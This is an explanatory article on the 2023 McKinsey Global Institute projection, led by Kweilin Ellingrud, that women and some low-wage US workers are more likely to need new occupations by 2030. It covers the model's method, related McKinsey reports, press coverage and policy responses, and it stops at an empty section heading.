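# Kweilin Ellingrud on women, low-wage workers and AI automation: the 2023 McKinsey finding

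## What did the 2023 report find, and how were the figures calculated?

In July 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) published *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, a projection of how the mix of jobs in the United States could change by 2030. MGI is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey and Company and is funded by the firm's partners. MGI estimated that women would be 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation by 2030, and that one group of low-wage workers would be about 14 times as likely to need one as the highest-paid workers. Both figures come from a model that combines automation with other forces, such as online shopping, an aging population and federal spending on infrastructure.

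Kweilin Ellingrud, the report's first-named author, is a McKinsey senior partner in Minneapolis and a director of MGI. *Our People*, MGI's staff directory, lists her subjects as the future of work, gender equality and productivity. McKinsey (2023) names six co-authors: Saurabh Sanghvi, Gurneet Singh Dandona, Anu Madgavkar, Michael Chui, Olivia White and Paige Hasebe.

Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023) give a central estimate of 11.8 million occupational transitions between 2022 and 2030. They define an occupational transition as a worker's projected need to leave an occupation because demand for it is shrinking. They divided the 11.8 million by total employment in 2022, about 158 million, and got a national average of 7.5 percent, or roughly one worker in thirteen.

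Spread over eight years, that is about 1.5 million transitions a year. The authors counted 8.6 million "occupational shifts" from 2019 to 2022, or nearly 2.9 million a year. They said this was about 50 percent more than in the previous three years, which implies around 1.9 million a year in that earlier period. The projected pace is therefore lower than the recent one. The comparison is rough because the authors subtracted estimated retirements from the historical counts but described no such subtraction for the projection. A year later, McKinsey (2024) still gave a figure of almost 12 million for the United States, which it called in line with the prepandemic norm.

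### From work activities to transitions

The total number of jobs in 2030 is an input to the model. Ellingrud and colleagues took the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 count of jobs by occupation and scaled it up to the total in the government's household survey to include farm workers and the self-employed. They then applied the bureau's growth rates to reach 2030. The bureau's projections assume full employment in the target year, so the model can show changes in the mix of occupations but not mass unemployment, whatever one assumes about AI.

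For the automation estimate, the authors first split some 850 occupations into about 2,100 activities, using the bureau's data and O*NET, a database that describes the content of occupations. They then matched each activity to one or more of 18 capabilities and assessed whether a known technology could perform it. This gives the technical potential, the share of working hours that machines could take over in principle. In the midpoint scenario, it was 62 percent in 2023.

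Employers do not automate everything they could, so the next step is to estimate automation adoption: the share of hours that technology would actually take over by a given year. Here the authors considered

- how long it takes to develop a working solution,
- whether the technology is economical compared with paying wages,
- how long adoption and deployment take.

McKinsey modeled an early scenario, with aggressive assumptions on all the key parameters, and a late one. In the early scenario, 55.3 percent of work hours are automated by 2030, compared with 3.7 percent in the late one. The midpoint scenario is the average of the two, 29.5 percent (it would have been 21.5 percent without generative AI). The 1.5 and 14 figures are both based on this midpoint.

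Automating some of an occupation's hours doesn't necessarily reduce its number of jobs, because demand for the occupation can rise at the same time. The authors therefore included other forces that raise or lower demand. Seven were long-term: rising incomes, health care for an aging population, technological innovation, infrastructure investment, education, the shift of unpaid housework and care into paid work, and the push to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero. For each, they estimated the jobs directly created or lost, then used tables of how industries buy from one another to estimate the indirect effects. They also included habits that the pandemic had strengthened, mainly remote work and e-commerce, and assumed that new occupations would appear at about the historical rate.

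These additions greatly affect the result. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics is one of the few professional fields where generative AI raises projected automation most, yet the authors projected 23 percent more jobs in that field by 2030. They projected 30 percent more jobs for health professionals, assuming the number of health workers per person over 65 would stay roughly constant. They projected 18 percent fewer jobs in office support, partly because software does the work and partly because fewer people come into offices.

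If projected demand for an occupation in 2030 is below its 2022 level, the report counts the shortfall as transitions. It describes a transition as a person losing a job involuntarily, to automation or any of the other trends, and being unable to find another in the same occupation because demand for it has fallen. An administrative assistant who takes the same job at another company has not made a transition, but one who becomes an office manager has, even though both jobs are in the broad category of office support. About nine million of the 11.8 million workers would have to change category altogether, like a waiter who becomes a delivery driver.

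The 11.8 million transitions are a gross figure, which does not subtract growth in some occupations from declines in others. For example, the model projects a net loss of 3.7 million office support jobs but 4.7 million transitions out of office support occupations, because some occupations in the category grow while others shrink. The gross figure is therefore compatible with the report's projection that the country will have more jobs in 2030 than in 2022.

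Nothing up to this point involves gender or race. Those enter only in the last step, where the authors laid data on who holds each job today over the projected losses. For any group the calculation amounts to this:

transition rate = (transitions in each occupation × the group's share of that occupation, summed over all occupations) ÷ the group's total employment

The relative likelihood is one group's rate divided by another's. If an occupation that is 80 percent female is projected to lose 100,000 jobs, the model assigns 80,000 of the transitions to women and 20,000 to men.

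The model assumes that each occupation keeps its present shares of women, men and other groups until 2030. A woman and a man in the same occupation therefore always have the same risk, and the difference between the sexes comes entirely from their working in different occupations. The actual ratio will differ from the projected one if young women stop becoming secretaries before 2030, or if employers who cut clerical staff tend to let the men go first. The model cannot account for either change.

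### The gender figure

Women make up 47 percent of the workforce in the report and 57 percent of the projected transitions. Men are then 53 percent of the workforce and 43 percent of the transitions, and the ratio follows:

(0.57 ÷ 0.47) ÷ (0.43 ÷ 0.53) = 1.21 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.5

Multiplying the national average of 7.5 percent by 1.21 for women and 0.81 for men means that about 9.1 percent of working women and 6.1 percent of working men would need a new occupation. That is about 6.7 million women and 5.1 million men. More than nine in ten workers of either sex would not need to change occupations.

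The printed wording, "1.5 times more likely", means 1.5 times as likely, although read strictly it could mean two and a half times as likely. The arithmetic rules out the strict reading, and so does Ellingrud's statement in McKinsey's *Generative AI*, a podcast episode about the report, that women were "about 50 percent more likely" than men to be in an occupation that needs to transition.

The McKinsey Global Institute attributed the gender gap to the large share of women in two shrinking fields. It projected a loss of about 3.7 million jobs in office support and 2.0 million in customer service, counting jobs held by both men and women. Counted as transitions, office support contributes 4.7 million and customer service and sales 2.7 million, together 63 percent of the national total. The occupations with the largest projected losses are clerks, with 1.6 million fewer jobs, retail salespeople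 with 830,000, administrative assistants with 710,000 and cashiers with 630,000. The gender ratio of 1.5 depends largely on these few kinds of work, so if the projection for office clerks is wrong, the ratio is very likely wrong too.

Women hold at least half of the jobs in nursing, health support and personal care, where the authors expected some of the largest job gains. Those gains do not lower women's count of transitions, because only shrinking occupations produce transitions. The ratio of 1.5 therefore does not imply that women would end the decade with fewer jobs than men, or even with fewer than they had in 2022.

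### The wage figure

Ellingrud and colleagues sorted occupations into five wage quintiles by average annual pay, weighted by employment. The quintile thresholds are in 2010 dollars, so they would be higher in 2022 dollars. A separate chart shows the transitions in each quintile, which add up to the total of 11.8 million.

| Wage quintile | Average annual pay | Projected transitions | Likelihood relative to the highest band |
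| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | $68,700 or more | 0.2 million | 1 |
| Second-highest | $49,500 to $68,700 | 1.3 million | not stated |
| Middle | $38,200 to $49,500 | 0.8 million | not stated |
| Second-lowest | $30,800 to $38,200 | 4.3 million | 14.3 |
| Lowest | under $30,800 | 5.2 million | up to 10 |

The 14-times figure therefore applies only to the second-lowest wage band. Workers in the lowest band are up to 10 times as likely as those in the top band to need a new occupation. Summaries can easily miss this distinction. The report's opening page describes lower-wage workers as "up to 14 times more likely" to need a change, and in the podcast Ellingrud applied the figure to everyone earning less than about $38,000, which includes both bands. Combining the two bands using the figures in the table gives a multiple between 11 and 12. Ellingrud also said the 14-times figure was the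 finding that had shocked her most: "14 times was really quite stunning to me."

According to a footnote in the report, the poorest workers are safer than those just above them mainly because of cost. Replacing the lowest-paid workers with technology may not make economic sense, but at a certain wage the calculation changes. This result reflects the comparison with wages in the adoption step. Also according to the footnote, some lower-wage jobs involve unpredictable physical work or dealing with customers in ways that do not suit automation. Growth in low-wage occupations is another likely reason, based on the report's projections, although the footnote does not mention it. Some of the fastest-growing occupations, including home health aides and nursing assistants, are also among the worst paid, and a growing occupation produces no transitions.

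The ratio of 14 is so high because the top band's transition rate is very small. The report doesn't give that rate, but its figures suggest it is about 1 percent. The chart axis for these rates ends at 15 percent, so the second-lowest band's rate must be below that. Because that rate is 14.3 times the top band's, the top band's rate can be at most 15 ÷ 14.3, or about 1.05 percent. It also can't be much lower. At 0.7 percent, the ratios and counts in the table would imply about 146 million workers in the highest band and the two lowest, leaving only 12 million of the country's 158 million for the two middle bands. At 1 percent, the same three bands hold about 102 million, which leaves a plausible 56 million for the middle two.

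These figures are consistent, however, only if the wage bands the report calls "quintiles" are unequal in size. If the transition rate in the highest-paid band were 1 percent, the lowest-paid band would contain about 52 million people, a third of the workforce, and the second-lowest about 30 million. The lowest band could then have more transitions than the second-lowest but a lower rate. Unequal bands would also be consistent with another split in the report, which labels occupations paying under $35,000 the bottom 30 percent but counts about 72 million people in them, or 46 percent of all workers.

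The ratio between the low-wage and top bands is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is only about 1 percent. If an extra shock added one percentage point to both rates, 14.3 and 1 percent, the ratio would fall from 14.3 to about 7.7 (15.3 ÷ 2), even though low-wage workers would be no better off and the gap between the bands would still be 13.3 points. If instead only the top band changed, with 250,000 transitions rather than the projected 200,000, those 50,000 people in a workforce of 158 million would lower the ratio to 11.4. The gender ratio is much less sensitive. Adding one point to both of its rates, 9.1 and 6.1 percent, lowers it only from 1.5 to 1.4.

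These grounds don't justify dismissing the wage finding. The two lowest wage bands account for almost 80 percent of all projected transitions, about 9.4 million people, and no plausible adjustment at the top of the wage scale changes that. This concentration is a more reliable way to express the result than the multiple of 14.

### The other ratios, and the missing ranges

Differences between the remaining groups are smaller. Workers without a bachelor's degree are 1.7 times as likely as graduates to need a new occupation, and account for about 8.9 million of the 11.8 million transitions. Black and Hispanic workers are each 1.1 times as likely as White workers to need one. Workers aged 18 to 24 are 1.4 times as likely as those aged 25 to 49, and workers over 50 are 1.1 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake because the groups overlap. A young woman without a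 degree who works as a cashier belongs to several of them, but her projected risk is the same as that of any other cashier.

The report gives a range for automation adoption, from 3.7 to 55.3 percent of hours, and describes it as very wide. It gives the ratios, 1.5 and 14.3, only for the midpoint scenario, not for the early or late one.

The total number of transitions would presumably be much smaller under late adoption, but the ratios might not shrink with it, because they depend on which occupations automation reaches. Generative AI adds 15 percentage points to adoption by 2030 in the early scenario and 1 point in the late scenario, and it most affects lawyers, engineers and other well-paid professionals. Faster adoption could therefore raise the top wage band's transition rate from about 1 percent and sharply reduce the ratio of 14, even as more low-wage workers lost their occupations.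 It is hard to guess whether the gender ratio would rise or fall, because that depends on how many women work in the professions that automation would reach next.

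## How does the finding fit Ellingrud's other work on gender and automation?

An earlier MGI study that Ellingrud co-wrote, *The future of women at work* (June 2019), found almost no difference between the sexes in projected job losses to automation. It projected that automation would displace 20 percent of women's jobs and 21 percent of men's by 2030, on average across ten countries. In the United States, the figures were 24 percent for women and 26 percent for men. These figures are for existing jobs lost to automation, without subtracting any new jobs.

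The ratio of 24 to 26 is about 0.9, compared with 1.5 in the 2023 finding. Both come from MGI projections to 2030 that bear Ellingrud's name, but they measure different things, and MGI changed its model between the two projections.

### The 2019 report

MGI released the study on 4 June 2019 at a Vancouver conference held by Women Deliver, an advocacy organization for women's health and rights. Women Deliver's press release, *New McKinsey Global Institute Report* (2019), said that women who moved successfully into new work could get more productive and better-paid jobs, while failure to make that move could widen existing gaps.

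The study covered six rich countries (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and four emerging ones (China, India, Mexico and South Africa). It used a midpoint automation scenario and assumed that women and men would keep their current shares of each occupation. The 2023 report also makes both of these choices, so neither can explain why the results differ.

In the 2019 findings, automation would displace similar shares of women's and men's jobs, but in different occupations. Women's losses were concentrated in clerical work, and men's in machine operation and skilled crafts. Job gains were also about equal. In the United States, new demand would add jobs equal to 19 percent of women's employment and 18 percent of men's. On these figures, American women would fare slightly better, with losses exceeding gains by five percentage points, compared with eight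 for men.

### Why the result changed

Ellingrud and colleagues compare their 2023 total with an MGI projection from February 2021 and explain the gender gap by women's large share of office support and customer service jobs. That share explains the 1.5-fold gap but not the change since 2019, because women held most clerical jobs then too, so any explanation of the change is inference.

One cause is the choice of measure. Displacement counts every job that automation removes, even in an occupation that is growing for other reasons, while a transition arises only where an occupation shrinks overall. In an invented example, an economy has 1,000 office clerks, 80 percent of them women, and 1,000 construction laborers, 90 percent of them men. Automation removes 250 jobs in each occupation, and new demand adds 50 jobs for clerks and 300 for laborers.

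| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employed at the start | 900 | 1,100 |
| Displaced by automation | 225 (25%) | 275 (25%) |
| Needing a new occupation | 160 (17.8%) | 40 (3.6%) |

Displacement is equal for the two sexes, but women are almost five times as likely as men to need a new occupation, because the clerks' occupation shrinks by 200 jobs and the laborers' grows by 50. The near parity of 2019 is therefore compatible with a large gap in transitions, even in the same model with the same inputs. The gap can exist even if job gains are also equal, because gains in growing occupations don't offset transitions out of shrinking ones.

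The model's contents also changed. In the McKinsey Global Institute's podcast episode about the 2023 report, Ellingrud gave two reasons for redoing the work: three years of COVID, and generative AI, which had "burst onto the scene about six months ago." McKinsey's *The future of work in America* lists remote work and e-commerce among its demand factors. Both reduce demand for workers in fields where many women work. Online shopping requires fewer cashiers and shop assistants, and half-empty offices need fewer receptionists.

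Generative AI is probably not the main reason for the gender gap. It raises projected automation most, by 14 to 16 percentage points, in four groups of occupations: science and technology, education, creative work, and business and law. Ellingrud and colleagues expected all four groups to keep adding jobs through 2030, so these groups account for few of the projected job transitions. Office and sales work was already declining before ChatGPT was released. Between 2019 and 2022, the authors counted 1.2 million shifts out of office support and 1.3 million out of customer service and sales.

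That history supports the direction of the projection better than its size. The two fields accounted for about 29 percent of all occupational shifts from 2019 to 2022, but the model projects that they will account for 63 percent of the transitions to 2030. Software that does clerical work, including generative AI, is an obvious possible reason the projected losses are far more concentrated than the recent ones. The published figures don't separate the software's effect on the gender ratio from the effects of e-commerce or remote work.

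Changes in men's occupations probably matter as much. In 2023 Ellingrud and her coauthors projected only a modest decline in production jobs, with about 1.4 million transitions out of production work, or 12 percent of the total, compared with 4.7 million out of office support. They expected construction, where nine in ten workers are men, to grow by 12 percent, or more than a million jobs. Part of that growth comes from the infrastructure law of 2021 and the climate spending of 2022, which no model from 2019 could have included. Federal money for roads and power lines can thus raise the gender ratio by keeping men's occupations from shrinking, even if no woman's job becomes less secure.

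The best test would be to count transitions by sex in the 2019 model's projections for each American occupation, using the 2023 report's method. If the ratio came out near 1.5, the difference in measure alone would explain the gap between the two studies. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the pandemic, generative AI and federal spending explain it instead. The example above suggests that the measure could account for much of the gap, but an invented economy with two occupations can't show how much.

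### The 2021 report in between

Ellingrud also co-wrote McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of work after COVID-19* (2021), which contains the projection that the 2023 report compares with its own total. The 2021 paper assessed the pandemic's lasting effects on labor demand, the mix of occupations and the skills employers would need. Its finding on gender was that in France, Germany and Spain, trends influenced by the pandemic would increase the number of necessary job transitions 3.9 times as much for women as for men.

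The 3.9 figure covers only the transitions that the pandemic added, so it is not an earlier version of the 1.5. It does show that MGI's projections had begun to look worse for women than for men almost two years before ChatGPT was released, which is further reason to doubt that generative AI created the gap.

In the 2021 report, US workers without a college degree were 1.3 times as likely as graduates to need a new occupation, and Black and Hispanic workers were each 1.1 times as likely as White workers. In 2023 the ratio for education had risen to 1.7, and those for race were unchanged. Ellingrud and colleagues also put the total number of US occupational transitions by 2030 almost 25 percent above the 2021 estimate, counting both the shifts that had already taken place and those still projected.

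### What stands in the way of a move

The 2019 report focused largely on what happens after women lose their jobs. Women and men who lose jobs at the same rate can still fare differently if one group is less able to retrain or relocate. The report named three obstacles that affect women more than men. Unpaid care for children and relatives takes time that could go into training, family duties and other constraints make it harder to move or travel for work, and women have less access to digital technology and the skills to use it. Mekala Krishnan, a co-author, said in Devex's *The future of women at work is alarming — and promising* that success in an automated economy would take skills, mobility and access to technology, "the very things that many women don't have."

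Unpaid care is the obstacle among these that reappears most clearly in Ellingrud's 2023 work. She and her colleagues noted that the number of working women in the United States took three full years to recover from the pandemic. They cited a McKinsey survey in which women named the cost or availability of childcare as their main reason for leaving the workforce voluntarily. They added that hiring managers hold career gaps against applicants who took time off for family.

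Care work also appears in the 2023 report as a source of jobs. As families pay for more of the care they once provided themselves, demand grows for childcare workers and home health aides. These jobs pay so little that a former office clerk who took one could lose income. The report acknowledges the problem in a chart titled "Women are underrepresented in high-growth and high-wage jobs."

The 2023 report still covers mobility and technology, but mostly as problems for everyone. It discusses jobs appearing in different places from the workers who need them, digital networks in rural areas and the shortage of technical skills. It does not use these to make a separate argument about women, though it mentions a program that encourages girls to study science and engineering. One reason may be that the 2019 study included India, Mexico and South Africa, where men's and women's access to the internet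 or to safe transport can differ much more than in the United States.

The 1.5 ratio does not account for any of these obstacles, because it estimates only who will need to change occupations, not who will succeed. It could understate women's disadvantage if childcare keeps some of them from retraining, or overstate it if women leaving office work find openings in health care more easily than men leaving factories do. Finding out would require following workers after they leave a shrinking occupation, which the 2023 model does not do.

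Ellingrud has continued to write on both subjects. In an August opinion article for *Fortune*, Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi (2023) named women among the workers whom generative AI would affect most. *The Broken Rung* (2025), which Ellingrud wrote with Lareina Yee and María del Mar Martínez, is about women's careers more generally. The title refers to the first promotion to manager, which women are less likely to get than men. Unlike the decline of an occupation, this problem also affects women in growing fields.

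### The 2026 update

In Ellingrud's most recent projection for the United States, *Workforce in motion*, published on September 29, 2026, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones over the next decade. That is close to the 2023 figure, but over a longer period.

| | 2023 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
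| Workers needing a new occupation | 11.8 million | about 11 million |
| Range | not stated | 6 to 16 million |
| Period | 2022 to 2030 | the decade to 2035 |
| Share of workers | 7.5% | about 7% |
| Concentration in the two lowest wage quintiles | almost 80% of transitions | more than 70% of declining employment |

The implied pace is about 1.1 million transitions a year, down from 1.5 million in the 2023 report. MGI did not raise its central estimate despite three years of rapid progress in AI, partly because its model again includes job creation. Ramírez and colleagues estimated that automation could reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth in AI itself and in the wider economy could add more than 40 million. Only about 11 million people would have to leave their occupations, because much of the change would happen within occupations as some tasks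 disappear and others expand.

The range, roughly 4 to 10 percent of the workforce, is an improvement on the 2023 finding. It depends on how fast employers adopt automation and how much adoption reduces the demand for workers. The authors also describe their figures as model outputs under a base set of assumptions, "not measurements of observed change."

They went further than the 2023 report in asking where displaced workers could go. They rated each possible move by demand for the new occupation, overlap in skills, pay, and the time it takes to get any legally required credential. A "direct" pathway involves little or no retraining and no loss of income. Only about 1.6 million of the 11 million workers who must move, or one in seven, have one. Almost half face an "unpaved" pathway, with large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credentials to earn. Employers ask for a credential or certification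 in about 85 percent of growing jobs, although in some cases they merely prefer it and could drop it.

The 2019 argument about unpaid care applies most strongly here. A secretary who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and a license, and someone who looks after children in the evenings will find that training harder to fit in. However, Ramírez and colleagues' published summary does not break down by gender either the workers who must move or the pathways open to them, so it cannot be used to confirm or revise the ratio of 1.5.

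The occupations in the 2026 summary provide mixed evidence about what a new gender ratio would be. Office support and retail are still among the main declining fields, and construction is still growing, which would keep the ratio above 1. But the declining fields now include transportation and logistics, whereas in 2023 MGI expected transportation jobs to grow by 9 percent by 2030. Men hold most of the jobs in trucking and freight, so losses there would add to men's transitions and lower the ratio.

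## How did the press and policy makers use the finding?

News outlets began covering the report on July 26, 2023, and many turned its two ratios into forecasts of jobs lost to AI. Policy makers seem to have used the ratios very little. When lawmakers, unions and women's organizations discussed AI and work over the next three years, they tended to cite other figures, some also from McKinsey.

### How the wording changed

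MGI estimated that workers in the second-lowest wage band were about 14 times as likely as the highest paid to need a new occupation, for a mixture of reasons. Axios' headline, *Low-wage earners are 14 times more likely to lose jobs to AI*, turns the need for a new occupation into a lost job, replaces the mixture of reasons with AI, and extends the estimate to all low-wage earners. The article itself is more careful. It refers to a need to change occupations and adds that this isn't necessarily a story of mass job loss, though it still applies "up to 14 times" to everyone earning $38,200 or less.

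CBS News' *Many low-wage service jobs could be eliminated by AI within 7 years* makes the same changes in its text. It attributes to Ellingrud the claim that jobs paying under $38,000 are 14 times as likely to be eliminated by generative AI "as other types of roles." The comparison with "other types of roles" is a fourth error, because the report compares low-wage workers only with the top wage band. The report's figures imply that about 82 million people are in the two lowest bands and 76 million are in the other three. With 9.4 million and 2.3 million transitions respectively, their rates would be roughly 11.5 and 3 percent, so low-wage workers would be about four times as likely as everyone else to need a new occupation.

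Quartz's *Women most likely to lose jobs to AI automation* said women were more likely than men to lose their jobs to AI, and Fox Business' *AI, automation more likely to negatively affect women workers than men* opened with nearly the same claim. Both then gave the McKinsey report's finding that women were 1.5 times more likely to need to move into new roles. The headline of Gulf News' *AI will take more jobs from women than men by 2030* mentions only AI, although the article also lists green investment, an aging population and lasting changes from the pandemic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI is more likely to snatch women's jobs* attributed the automation of 30 percent of work hours to generative AI, but that is the report's figure for all automation.

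Of these changes, "job loss" is the easiest to defend, because the report defines a transition as involuntary displacement. But the model calculates a fall in demand for an occupation, and employers can meet some of that fall by not replacing clerks who retire or quit. Attributing the whole result to AI is more misleading, because it leaves out other causes that the model includes and that policy would have to treat differently.

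Miller (2023) kept closer to the report in *Women will be more likely to be forced to switch occupations*, a Bloomberg story that *Fortune* also ran. Miller wrote of a need to change occupations and named the drive for net-zero emissions as a cause alongside AI. Bloomberg Law ran an excerpt of the story as *Women Workers to Be Hurt More Than Men by AI Wave* (2023), but that headline names only AI as a cause. A week later, Crouse (2023) wrote in *Gen AI to Increase US Production* that generative AI would change many jobs but not replace them, which fairly summarizes what the report says about that technology.

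Some coverage was also too optimistic. Axios said that displaced low-wage workers were likely to find better-paying jobs. This is partly an assumption in the report. According to a note to its chart of wage movements, workers move to a higher wage band if their own has too few jobs. The report's totals suggest that most would not move up. The two lowest bands have 9.4 million transitions but a net loss of only 1.1 million jobs, so growing low-wage occupations must add about 8.3 million jobs. Displaced low-wage workers are obvious candidates to fill them.

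### What Ellingrud told reporters

Ellingrud distinguished clearly between high and low earners, telling Axios that higher earners' jobs would "shift and change" without forcing them to look for new ones. She told CBS News that AI would alter most jobs requiring a degree without eliminating them. For example, a nurse might spend less time entering medications into a computer and more with patients. This matches the report's general finding, though not for every professional job. Ellingrud and colleagues projected 676,000 transitions out of business and legal occupations and expected paralegal jobs to decline.

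Ellingrud's looser statements help explain the headlines. On McKinsey's podcast, she said that generative AI alone could automate almost 10 percent of tasks and that the effect was "much more concentrated on lower-wage jobs." She added that people in those jobs were 14 times as likely as high earners to lose their work or have to change occupation. The report's first author thus linked generative AI to job loss among all low-wage workers. Her remark about concentration also conflicts with the report, in which generative AI adds most to automation in professional work.

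The August article in *Fortune* was more careful about causes. Chui and colleagues wrote that "automation and other structural changes" had already had big effects on people earning less than $38,200. But they also wrote that generative AI could accelerate these trends, "resulting in" the 14-fold difference, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the technology produces the ratio.

### How much of the finding is due to generative AI?

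Generative AI raised projected automation in 2030 from 21.5 to 29.5 percent of work hours, so it accounts for 8 of the 29.5 points, or 27 percent. That share describes automated hours across the whole economy and can't be applied to the ratios, because generative AI affects some occupations much more than others and automation is only one of the forces in the model.

Generative AI adds 14 to 16 points in the four professional fields it affects most, and 3 to 9 points in the other thirteen fields, which include office support and sales. Ellingrud and colleagues also listed 18 narrower groups of occupations in which it adds more than 10 points. The largest increase, 22 points, is for lawyers and judges. Office clerks, administrative assistants, cashiers and retail salespeople are not on the list.

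Saurabh Sanghvi, a co-author of the report, said on the same podcast that the 21 percent of work that was automatable before generative AI was "having an impact on our findings more than some of the recent increase." His examples were robotics and ordering kiosks in fast food. Axios's examples were also mostly older technology: kiosks at McDonald's and self-checkouts at CVS. Its third example, front-office staff who never came back after the pandemic, is an effect of remote work rather than automation.

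The report does not separate these effects for women or for low-wage workers. Its charts of transitions use the scenario that includes generative AI, and it gives no matching results for a scenario without generative AI. To measure generative AI's contribution, MGI would have to rerun the model with automation at 21.5 percent, keep everything else the same, and recalculate the transitions for each group.

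A run without generative AI could even produce a higher wage ratio. If transitions fell by a tenth in the second-lowest band and by a quarter in the top band, where the technology affects more of the work, the ratio would rise from 14.3 to about 17. These percentages are invented, but they show that generative AI could add many low-wage transitions while narrowing the relative gap. Generative AI probably accounts for a minority of the transitions in the 2023 projection, and its effect on the two ratios is unknown.

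Its share may be larger in MGI's newer work. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Catlin (2026) and a McKinsey colleague estimated that automation could handle four-fifths of working hours in office and administrative jobs. That figure also covers all kinds of automation.

### Which remedies did the authors propose?

The report's main proposal is to help people leave shrinking occupations. Employers would hire for skills instead of degrees, as IBM and Hilton had begun to do. Pennsylvania had dropped the degree requirement for more than 90 percent of its state government jobs. Companies, colleges, nonprofits and unions would train workers on a much larger scale. McKinsey helped found one of the programs the report describes, Generation, which offers unemployed young people technical courses of four to 12 weeks.

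For women, Ellingrud and colleagues also proposed affordable childcare, fairer treatment of career gaps and paid programs for people returning to work. They said individual employers could not provide childcare on a large enough scale, and noted that attempts to win federal funding for universal childcare had failed. They said the infrastructure law required contractors to provide childcare for their workers, and suggested this requirement as one model. The requirement might also bring more women into construction, where they hold about one job in ten.

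The report projects that construction will add just over a million jobs by 2030, while its figures imply that about 6.7 million women will need a new occupation. If women took every added job, the new jobs would employ about a sixth of them. At their present share of construction jobs, women would take only around 100,000.

Care work could absorb many more workers. MGI projected 3.8 million additional jobs for nurses, aides and medical assistants. Registered nursing pays well but requires years of training, while home health aides and childcare workers, most of them women, earn little. Ellingrud and colleagues said that meeting demand may depend on "upgrading the quality of those jobs," but their recommendations chapter proposes neither a wage floor nor public money to raise pay. Pay was still low in 2026, when Catlin reported that 92 percent of healthcare support jobs were in the two lowest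 wage quintiles.

The *Fortune* article a few weeks later kept the advice on training and hiring but left out childcare, construction and the quality of care jobs. Chui and colleagues proposed the same solution for women as for everyone else. They wrote mainly for employers and mentioned that McKinsey had doubled the number of schools where it recruits.

### Did policy makers cite the ratios?

There is little public evidence that legislators, government economists, unions or international bodies relied on either ratio. McKinsey does come up in Congress, but usually for other figures. An October 2025 Senate report that warned of mass unemployment from AI, described in GlobeSt's *AI automation threatens decades of workforce stability* (2025), used a McKinsey estimate that AI tools could automate as much as 70 percent of employees' current tasks. Walton told the House education and workforce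 committee that AI would probably increase total employment, and cited a McKinsey survey in which 78 percent of organizations used AI. Neither figure concerned women or low-wage workers in particular.

The Senate held a hearing on AI at work three months after the MGI report came out. According to IAPP's *Senate subcommittee hearing focuses on potential regulations for workplace AI use*, senators mostly asked how AI could make workers more productive, and Senator John Hickenlooper said that employees had "nothing to be afraid of." He also spoke of the need for sufficient training, which is similar to the remedy MGI proposed.

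Senator Blunt Rochester raised the risk to women at a 2026 hearing, but her numbers did not come from McKinsey. According to her office, she cited the National Partnership for Women and Families, an advocacy group, for the claim that women hold over half of the most AI-vulnerable jobs. The group's own figure is much higher, at 83 percent. Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) reported it in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers*, building on research by Manning and Aguirre. They used it to argue for stronger bargaining rights, a say for workers in how employers introduce AI, and better unemployment insurance.

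One likely reason for their choice is that Manning and Aguirre identified 15 vulnerable occupations, so the National Partnership could look up who works in them and break the result down by sex and race. MGI published transitions only for broad fields and job losses only for the largest declining occupations, which makes its ratios hard for others to update or apply to another group.

The International Labour Organization used its own measure of exposure to AI to argue for social dialogue and less segregation between men's and women's occupations in a brief, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Gen AI occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work* (2026). The OECD also relied on its own research for a policy brief on women, men and AI.

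At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Carlos Aramayo of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE said that hotels were eliminating front-desk and phone-operator jobs as AI took over the work, MeriTalk reported. These are the kinds of office and customer service jobs behind MGI's ratios, but Aramayo was describing present job losses. In a 2025 Brookings podcast, Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, and Brookings researcher Molly Kinder discussed how unions could protect workers from displacement by generative AI.

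Senator Jim Banks is sponsoring a bill, with Hickenlooper's support, that would add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Answers broken down by sex and pay could show whether the pattern MGI projected is appearing.

### Retraining or labor standards?

Green (2020) set out a different approach in *Women and the future of work in the United States*, three years before the MGI finding. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grant-making organization, published the report after a 2019 meeting of scholars and advocates. Green argued that debate about the future of work pays too much attention to what machines can do and too little to existing inequality and who has power at work. In Green's view, training can widen workers' opportunities when policies also address those problems. Green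 therefore called for labor protections that cover more workers and for giving workers a part in designing and introducing new technology.

MGI's own totals partly support this argument. If growing low-wage occupations add about 8.3 million jobs, training can change who fills them but won't by itself change what they pay. Free tuition also doesn't replace the months of wages workers lose while they train. Catlin acknowledged that, for this reason, a worker with modest savings or a child to care for can rationally turn down a course that would pay off over ten years.

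Defenders of retraining can reply that labor standards don't create demand for an occupation. A union contract can secure notice and severance for cashiers, but it can't bring back customers who now shop online. Employers could also remove many of the barriers to better jobs without new laws. By Catlin's count, the law requires a credential in only 38 percent of growing jobs, while in another 47 percent the credential is an employer's preference. In 2026 Senate testimony, Heck, of the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, likewise argued for recognizing the skills of more than 70 million workers without four-year degrees.

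Higher pay could also speed up automation, since MGI attributes the bottom wage band's lower risk partly to cheap labor. This concern applies more to cashiers than to home health aides, whose work involves physical care that machines still do badly. Ellingrud and colleagues also listed labor laws among the things that slow the adoption of automation.

The two approaches address different risks for a woman leaving clerical work. Skills-based hiring could help an administrative assistant become a project manager, and Catlin found that 58 percent of the work in that job was already familiar to administrative assistants. If the available job is home health aide, she may need only about a month of training, and her pay will depend much more on labor standards and public funding for care than on further training.

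## Do other studies and employment data support the finding?

Like MGI, most other research finds that automation threatens women's jobs more than men's, mainly because so many women do clerical work. MGI's finding about low-wage workers has weaker support. Studies of generative AI usually find well-paid work more exposed, and the clearest recent result for low-paid workers is about their wages, not whether they kept their occupations.

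### Women's and men's employment since 2017

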